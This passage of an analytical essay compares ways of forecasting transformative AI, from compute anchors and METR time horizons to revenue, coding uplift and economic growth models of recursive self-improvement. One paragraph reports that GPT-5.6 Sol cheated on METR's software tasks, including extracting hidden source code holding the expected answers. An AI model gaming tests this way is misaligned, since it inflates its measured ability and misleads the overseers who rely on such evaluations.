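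The earlier forecasts come partly from faster growth and partly from a lower estimate of the compute needed for full automation. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but according to Crox, those numbers alone move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. He assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% requires a million-fold increase in effective compute. The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and after Crox allowed for slower growth in spending and research, his average was 2030.

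Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. Forecasters have much better measurements of the growth rate, but the requirement still depends, as it did when the method began, on someone's judgement of how close current systems are.

AI systems have so far tested only the low end of the anchors' range. Crox estimates that the best systems of late 2024 used about 10^27 effective FLOP, roughly Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor. Those systems didn't transform the economy, which is some evidence against an anchor she already considered unlikely. If effective compute kept growing 12-fold a year, it would pass the short-horizon median of 10^31 in about 2028 and reach about 10^33 in 2030.

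Growth is unlikely to continue at that rate for long afterwards. Crox thinks that after about 2030 each new generation of data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars per company, and that offering the resulting systems to customers would cost as much again. Having less computing power could also slow the improvement of algorithms, because researchers need it to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence, but assumes that software improvements alone will not cause runaway progress. If the requirement is 10^38 FLOP, the fast growth of the 2020s may end before anyone reaches that level, and Karnofsky's upper limit could move decades later.

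### How fast do algorithms improve?

Even the figure that Cotra's critics use to correct her is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that the computation requirement halves every 8 months (Epoch), 6 months (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) or 7½ months (a paper on the price of AI). These are all close to a threefold gain a year, but *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* favours a fourfold to sixfold gain.

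The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a far higher rate. It tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training computation. The computation needed to match a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year, halving every two to three months. This measures how little computation developers need to catch up with an existing system, which they can do partly by using improvements made after the main stage of training. The best systems don't necessarily advance at the same rate.

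The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the task and the size of the model. Alexander reports that later research found rates differing by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet at image recognition was an easy task on which many of the gains had already been made, so it was a poor basis for forecasting progress at the frontier. Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones. Compared with the networks it replaced, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves far more computation in a large training run than in a small one. Developers therefore get some "algorithmic progress" from enlarging their models, so multiplying separate growth rates for algorithms and computation can misrepresent what would happen if one of them slowed.

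### What training compute leaves out

Since 2024, developers have also improved their systems by letting them do more computation while answering a question. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* treats this as the kind of change Yudkowsky expected, because it altered the relation between training computation and ability that Cotra relied on. Alexander sees it as a modest change in the trend. A commenter on the reply agrees with Alexander, arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Either way, a forecaster who tracks only training computation will miss part of the improvement.

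Training computation has also become harder to measure because leading developers now rarely disclose it. Crox had to estimate the frontier of late 2024 from public data on Llama 3.1, which Meta had released openly, and guesses about OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MIRI's analysis had a similar problem. In the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, its author agrees that leaving out proprietary models without good computation estimates is a weakness, though he expects the omission to make the measured rate too low.

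A company's total spending on computing is a poor guide to the size of its training runs. A comment on Crox's update cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while the company's total computing bill for 2024 was $7 billion. Assuming that the whole bill went into one training run would overestimate its size about 17-fold. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, that error shifts a forecast date by little more than a year. Spending is more misleading as a measure of the growth rate, because a company can change how it divides its computers between training, experiments and customers without telling anyone.

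## Which measure of AI progress should be extrapolated today?

A forecaster can track what AI systems achieve rather than spending or training computation. Measures of achievement include the systems' test scores, the length of the tasks they complete, what customers pay for them, how many firms use them, and how much they speed up programming. All of these had risen quickly by late 2026, but extrapolating them puts similar milestones anywhere from under a year to five years away.

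### Benchmarks that run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage an AI system gets right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why nobody can extrapolate these scores very far. Systems soon get almost everything right (saturation), and scores on the harder test that follows aren't comparable with the old ones. In 2013 a forecaster could have used past speech-recognition scores to estimate those of 2015, but not to foresee that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Human-level performance, the usual threshold, has also been a poor guide to usefulness. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

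Perplexity can't saturate at 100%. In November 2026 OpenAI published its own perplexity measurements and proposed them as a yardstick for the whole industry. But perplexity misses a great deal of progress. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart. Extrapolating perplexity in those years would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped, but OpenAI was improving its systems by other means, mainly by training them to reason after they had learned from text. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Yudkowsky repeated the older objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

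### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets around saturation by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a system's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose systems A and B score 50% and 88% on an old test, while B and C score 12% and 50% on a harder one. If a is 1 for both tests, B is 2 units above A, and C is 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, although they never took the same test. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores it has, then rescales the result.

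Epoch put GPT-6 Astra, the leading system, at 167 in September 2026. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a growth rate of 15 points a year. The points have no meaning on their own, so the index alone doesn't show what a system at 200 could do. Forecasters often translate index scores into time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points double the horizon at 80% success. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. But a forecast that uses this translation also has all the problems of the time horizon.

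The index's growth rate may be changing too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and found that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate depends partly on systems the company hasn't released. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's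 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group estimates a system's time horizon:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times.
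2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers rescore any runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve can be written as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. In spring 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was about 4 hours. Taken at face value, these figures make k equal to 1, so the odds of success are simply h/t. They are even at 16 hours, 4 to 1 at 4 hours and 9 to 1 at a little under 2 hours. For odds of 99 to 1, the task would have to be one that takes a person about 10 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

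The result also depends on the shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable alternatives would lower the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally doesn't affect how fast they grow. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR used more skilled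 people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling follows almost automatically from the choice of curve, because solving one more task keeps a new system on the line. The curve helps turn a steady gain in tasks solved into exponential growth. But it doesn't determine how soon developers produce a system that can solve more tasks, so it can't explain why the doubling takes four months instead of two years. *WeirdML time horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a different benchmark, although its estimates of how long the tasks would take people came from language models.

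Other critics reject the measure itself. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR's human testers are a small, biased sample. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks but think it is a mistake to measure a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it.

### Test tasks and real work

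METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. Each task's length is based on how long it takes people with no background knowledge of it, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

Naam estimates the gap from OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, he finds a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. The horizons that forecasters infer from the ECI are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. METR's use of people without background knowledge might explain as much as a tenfold difference, which would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work.

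Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This is the most serious evidence against those extrapolations, because it concerns the growth rate as well as the level. But employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would lower its success rate on tasks of a given length and hide some of the progress.

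METR has begun to test more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, growth remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate the newest systems "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but two ratings on a verbal scale aren't enough to fit a curve.

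The choice of tasks can matter more than years of progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast drops to hours or days.

METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. Six AI systems had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress. The measure accounts for cost and the need for new ideas, but one contest isn't enough to establish a trend.

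### From 16 hours to a working month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. A 16-hour horizon would have to double log₂(167/16), or 3.4, times to reach it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for systems released since 2024 and 196 days for the full series since 2019. The ECI implies a doubling time of four months, which is between the two. The table shows the wait, counted from the date a system reached each starting point.

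| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Mythos Preview, 50% success) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 4 hours (Mythos Preview, 80% success) | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 35 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own work, 80% success) | 9.3 | 27 months | 37 months | 60 months |

The values in the first row alone more than double from left to right, depending on how far back the forecaster looks. No period is obviously correct. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. A short period picks up a real change of pace sooner but gives more weight to a few noisy points. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that the recent fast growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement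 learning, in which a system practises tasks and learns from its successes, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

The starting point is uncertain too, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in the spring. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The system solved so many of the hardest tasks that METR could hardly set an upper limit on its horizon.

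GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as any attempt to exploit a fault in the test or use a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the system extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The lower figure is almost four doublings short of a working month, while the higher one exceeds it. METR considers neither figure reliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

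The higher the threshold, the more a forecast depends on whether the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling takes 4 months, ten doublings take 40 months. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. If each later one takes 10% longer, ten take 64 months. Some forecasters expect the doublings to shorten, because a machine that could do any human task would have an infinite horizon, but there is too little data to show how quickly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this rate alone in the AI Futures Project's model could move its main milestone from 2028 to 2049.

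### Revenue and adoption

Revenue measures usefulness more directly than a test score does, because customers use AI on their own messy problems and can stop paying if it is too unreliable. Revenue also has no maximum score. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is its current rate of sales projected over a full year, rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that it was above $65 billion at the end of July.

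The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, which at the current pace is tenfold a year. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests that programming might count as automated once revenue from AI coding is about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. A broader threshold could be annual revenue of $6 trillion, roughly a sixth of what the world might spend on knowledge work. A company starting from $65 billion a year would reach that in 2 years if its revenue grew tenfold annually, 2½ years if it grew sixfold, and 6½ years if it only doubled.

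Anthropic's revenue can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. It rose about 300-fold between 2023 and spring 2026, and two more rises of that size would take it to $2.7 quadrillion a year, about 24 times the world economy's present output. Even if revenue in the trillions would be strong evidence of transformative AI, as some people argue, that gives no reason to expect revenue to reach that level. The trend could also end because customers have bought all they need of a useful but limited product.

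Revenue can also rise or fall without a change in what AI can do. If the price of AI work fell by two-thirds and customers bought twice as much, revenue would drop by a third while AI did twice the work. A company can raise sales by moving computers from research to serving customers, or by building more data centres with investors' money. If its customers depend on investors too, a fall in investment could cut revenue while AI kept improving. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its revenue curve ignores profit margins and how companies divide computing between research and customers. It therefore uses a median growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

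Adoption, the share of firms that use AI, is less affected by price changes. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, it rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to summer 2026. But a share can't grow exponentially for long. Every firm would be using AI in about five years if the share kept growing at the same percentage rate, or in 13 years if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points each year. As with Starr's forecast for electricity, the data don't show where the curve will level off. Full adoption wouldn't be a threshold for transformative change either, because the survey counts a firm that drafts emails with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

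### How much faster AI makes coding

The AI Futures Project prefers a metric it calls coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. The project uses it to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A simple version of the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI provides no speed-up, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated in mid-2026 that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

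| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months |
| Doubling time of 3½ months | 15 months |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 months |

An error in the threshold matters much less here than an error in the present value. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Some of this apparent growth may come from comparing different groups, since the earlier figure was the median for 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean from another survey. By October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model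 reported that it made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, that would put the automated coder only about four months away, but METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence.

Uplift is a better target than a time horizon because it measures the effect the forecaster cares about. But it is harder to measure, since programmers have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Faster coding also does not necessarily lead to much faster production of finished software, as the gap between coding activity and software releases showed.

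### Three anchors for one forecast

The AI Futures Project combines horizon, uplift and revenue in one model. The model forecasts effective compute, and each metric provides a different way to estimate how much an automated coder would require. With horizons or revenue, the forecasters relate the metric to effective compute and guess its value when the automated coder arrives. With uplift, they set its present level and growth rate, and the model calculates when AI could handle the full range of coding tasks.

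Each forecaster then weights the three methods, with uplift getting the most weight. The methods produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because all three methods use the same forecast of effective compute and the same people guessed the settings. They tried not to look at the results while choosing those settings, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. One of them had also seen the simple uplift model's prediction before setting his uplift figures.

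Forecasts have also changed with the choice of measure. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because the forecasters switched to METR's revised set of tasks, which changed how they measured existing systems.

### Forecasting from difficulty

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), the economist Ege Erdil argues that extrapolating from what AI can do now will miss most of what matters. He accepts that past performance is often the better guide for tasks AI already does at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, he would start from how difficult they are and what resources a human brain needs to learn them.

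His historical examples are persuasive. A 2016 table of important AI abilities in *Harvard Business Review* left out programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation, all of which people considered central by 2025. In the years before that, economists had described AI as a prediction machine because the systems of the time were good at prediction.

Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024 when he estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be worthwhile. A 15% cost saving raises productivity on the automated tasks by about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for a slightly better version of existing language models, but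 he expects AI to take on tasks outside the 20%.

His own estimate starts from the brain's running computation, lifetime learning and data. Developers could already match these for most tasks by 2025, but they still lacked an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one will take between the computation developers had already used, at most 10^30 FLOP, and 10^45 FLOP, with every power of ten equally likely. If developers increase their cumulative computation a thousandfold by 2030, they cover 3 of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be considerably higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computation.

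The result depends heavily on the upper limit. Lowering the limit from 10^45 to 10^40 would raise the 20% to 30%, and lowering it to 10^35 would raise it to 60%. Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra also applies here, since the brain is evidence that a task is possible but not of how much computation an engineer's method will need. Erdil's approach helps forecasters notice that a future system may do things no current chart covers, but it doesn't provide a series they can check every few months.

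### Why the forecasts differ

The forecasts with the shortest timelines rely on tasks that a computer can score. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that growth of about tenfold a year pointed to a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, even with an expected slowdown. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagreed with the project and thought it slightly less likely than not that AI would be able to fully automate AI research in 2027.

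Forecasts based on employees' own work or the economy predict slower progress. Naam thinks the figures from OpenAI and Google undermine predictions of imminent superintelligence, and Acemoglu's 0.7% would hardly show up in the growth statistics. These forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things, but forecasts differ even for tasks of the same nominal length. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a forecaster who starts from METR's tests would have expected AI to complete tasks that take a person a working month, with 80% success, by late 2027 or early 2028. One who starts from OpenAI's own work gets late 2029 at the same rate, and later still if progress there remains as slow as Naam found it.

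## Would progress in machine intelligence speed up every other field?

A forecaster can use AI progress to predict a wider transformation only if better AI speeds up other fields. The case for such a speedup is stronger for AI than for computing power, because a capable enough machine could do inventors' work instead of just helping them calculate.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. His reasoning has four steps:

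1. People will build a machine that can at least match the best human inventors.
2. Designing machines is a task for inventors, so this machine could design a better one.
3. The better machine could design a better one still, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".
4. The resulting machines would take over invention in every other field.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Earlier, Good (1962) expected medicine to "make giant strides every month" and worried about overpopulation once machines had helped to eliminate disease. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

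The missed date barely weakens the argument, because none of the steps depends on it. The third step is a bigger problem, since a machine that improves its successor doesn't necessarily start an explosion. If a 10% improvement leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 20%. If it leads to 11% and then 12.1%, the gains keep growing.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this difference as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Improvements compound only if the number is above 1, which requires the feedback to outpace the growing difficulty of research. The number need not pass 1 at any particular level of AI capability, so a forecaster can't date the explosion by predicting when AI will reach a fixed level.

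### The debate of 2008

In *Friendliness Factors* and the blog posts that followed, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008) debated how suddenly machine intelligence would change the world. Much of their disagreement was about what to extrapolate.

Hanson compared AI with earlier changes in the rate of growth. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Based on the pattern of his growth modes, he thought another change would be well overdue within a century and would bring a doubling time of a week to a month.

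Yudkowsky objected that a trend is a poor guide once its causes change. Human engineers produced Moore's law, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If better-designed minds thought a million times as fast, he argued, progress ought to speed up. A million-fold speed-up, taken literally, would cut a two-year doubling time to about one minute, but Yudkowsky made no such forecast. He thought his reasoning could support "things should speed up here" but not a particular growth rate.

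He divided forecasting problems into three kinds. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before the first launch because they understand every part of the problem. For a familiar kind of project, where people tend to be too optimistic, the record of similar projects is a better guide than a detailed plan. For something truly new, he thought the record is unreliable too, because people end up arguing about which past cases are similar. A forecaster then has to reason about causes and accept loose conclusions.

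Yudkowsky's objection works well against the examples of farming and industry, since human brains hardly changed between them. It is weaker against Hanson's full list, because the arrival of animal brains and of humans did change how well anything on Earth could think. But those are also the two oldest cases, with the poorest data. Yudkowsky's alternative gives no date or rate, and he couldn't think of a historical case that had tested his kind of reasoning against extrapolation. Hanson gave precise doubling times, but also a 25% to 50% chance that his series would not continue.

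*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later scored each man's incidental predictions from the debate and found that Hanson probably did a little better. But Hanson also expected engineers to copy human brains in software before they programmed AI directly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying. The main dispute is still open because nobody has built the kind of machine it concerned.

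Christiano, who took over Hanson's side of the argument, proposed world output as a test. He expects output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would have some warning. Yudkowsky replied that he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, forecasters will see no earlier speed-up in the economy or any other field.

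### When machines replace labour

Economists have tried to replace Hanson's analogy with a mechanism. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) starts with the feedback between population and ideas in Kremer's model. In the data he uses, annual growth first exceeded 0.03% in about 5000 BC, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The feedback stopped in the late nineteenth century, when richer people began to have fewer children. If AI could do people's work, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and the feedback would resume.

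Davidson concludes that explosive growth (more than 30% a year) is plausible by 2100 but far from certain. He also takes stagnation seriously. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while growth in income per person has stayed constant. Without AI that can replace researchers, slower population growth would probably mean slower growth in their number, and so in income. In a survey of economists, all the respondents thought growth in income per person would probably stay below 5% a year until 2100. But the survey didn't include the longer record or mention advanced AI, so they may not have considered Davidson's mechanism.

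Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how strong the returns to research must be. They write output as

Y = AK^β,

where A is productivity and K is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers. If K doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^β before any new research. Research then raises A, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. Growth accelerates if

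β + r > 1,

where r is the percentage rise in productivity that eventually follows from a 1% rise in research effort. Economists' estimates for the United States put r at about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68.

Today's economy has a total below 1 because investment can't buy more people. Labour accounts for about 70% of production in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, which leaves a β of 0.3 and a total of 0.62. If AI could replace all labour, β would be close to 1 and the total about 1.32. Doubling the machines and AI workers would eventually multiply output by 2.5. In the simplest version, where tasks substitute for one another fairly easily, AI would have to take over a little more than half of labour's contribution to push the total past 1.

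Their second argument doesn't need any research. If AI workers are cheap enough, simply building more of them produces explosive growth. The condition is that one AI worker costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At 2023 hardware prices, and with the brain at 10^15 FLOP a second, a worker would cost about $15,000, and saving 20% of output would be enough. If the brain's figure is ten times higher, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. Hardware that halves in price every 2.5 years would close that gap in about eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots and the effect of enormous demand on the price of chips.

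### Tasks that machines can't do

Weak links, the tasks that hold back output when others can't replace them, are the obvious objection. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much they would matter. Suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of every task except for a share f. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and is below 1, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

When f is 10% and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Unlimited output from the automated tasks raises the total tenfold, and moving all workers into the remaining 10% of tasks raises it tenfold again.

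| Share of tasks machines can't do | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million-fold | 36,000-fold | 89-fold |
| 10% | 1 million-fold | 3,200-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 4,100-fold | 128-fold | 8-fold |

The largest figures aren't believable as forecasts because they come from treating AI's output as unlimited. If AI supplied only nine times as much input to each task as people do now, total output could rise at most about tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. Even the lowest figure in the table would still be a huge change, and it would count as explosive growth if it happened within eight years.

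Weak links can also hide an acceleration until late. Suppose σ is again 0.5 and AI automates one percentage point of all tasks each year. Over the first 50 years, output rises fourfold, or 2.8% a year, which looks like normal growth. As automation goes from 90% to 95% of tasks, output quadruples again in only five years, or 32% a year. A forecaster who extrapolated AI's measured effect from the first few decades would have badly underestimated later growth, but would have been right if automation had stopped at 50%.

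Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections. They rate five, including regulation, slow automation and shortages of land or energy, as unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and the other four as very unlikely to. They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, given AI that can do most or all human work. This caution is reasonable because nobody has tested the growth models anywhere near the conditions they describe.

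### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. That pace would become more difficult to sustain as new ideas got harder to find.

If productivity normally rises 1% a year, a century of progress multiplies it by 2.7. If r is 0.32, as estimated, research effort has to rise about 22-fold over that century to keep up the pace. To fit that progress into a decade, research effort must be 10 times its present level at the start and about 220 times by the end. This assumes that doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery. If researchers get in each other's way, so that it takes four times the effort to double the pace, research effort must be 100 times its present level at the start and about 2,200 times by the end.

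An AI workforce might grow that fast, though no human workforce could. According to *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, AI's cognitive labour has been growing hundreds of times as fast as that of humans. If AI matched all human research effort and then grew tenfold a year, it would reach 220 times the present level in less than two and a half years. So the growing difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't by itself rule out the estimate. But the calculation assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, which is much more doubtful in most sciences.

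### Experiments take time

Suppose a new drug needs four years of design and six years of trials. A machine that did the design instantly would cut the total from ten years to six, but even a much smarter machine couldn't cut it further unless researchers found a way to shorten the trials. Machines could also speed up medicine by choosing better candidates. If one candidate in ten now succeeds in trials and AI raises that to two in ten, doctors get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial takes just as long. The time needed for experiments delays the first results more than it limits the rate of later discoveries.

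AI research also requires experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If automated researchers produce ideas faster than a company can test them, the supply of chips limits progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites attempts to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental computing, but the results were inconclusive.

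Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" capability, which helps improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. The feedback in AI research needs only the narrow kind. An AI system might become very good at optimising software, where a computer can check each attempt in seconds, but improve very little at running a factory. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) objects that automating AI research won't quickly produce general superintelligence, because machines also have to learn from slow contact with the real world. Narrow progress may still spread, for example if an automated researcher discovers a way for AI systems to learn from far fewer examples, but Good's fourth step doesn't follow automatically from his third.

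### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, try to measure the feedback inside AI research. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. In their model, this requires

a × u × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises 1%, u is the proportional rise in research effort for each point AI gains on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and c is the number of index points AI gains each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

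They take a to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, and they take c to be 6.5. AI progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each index point raised research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

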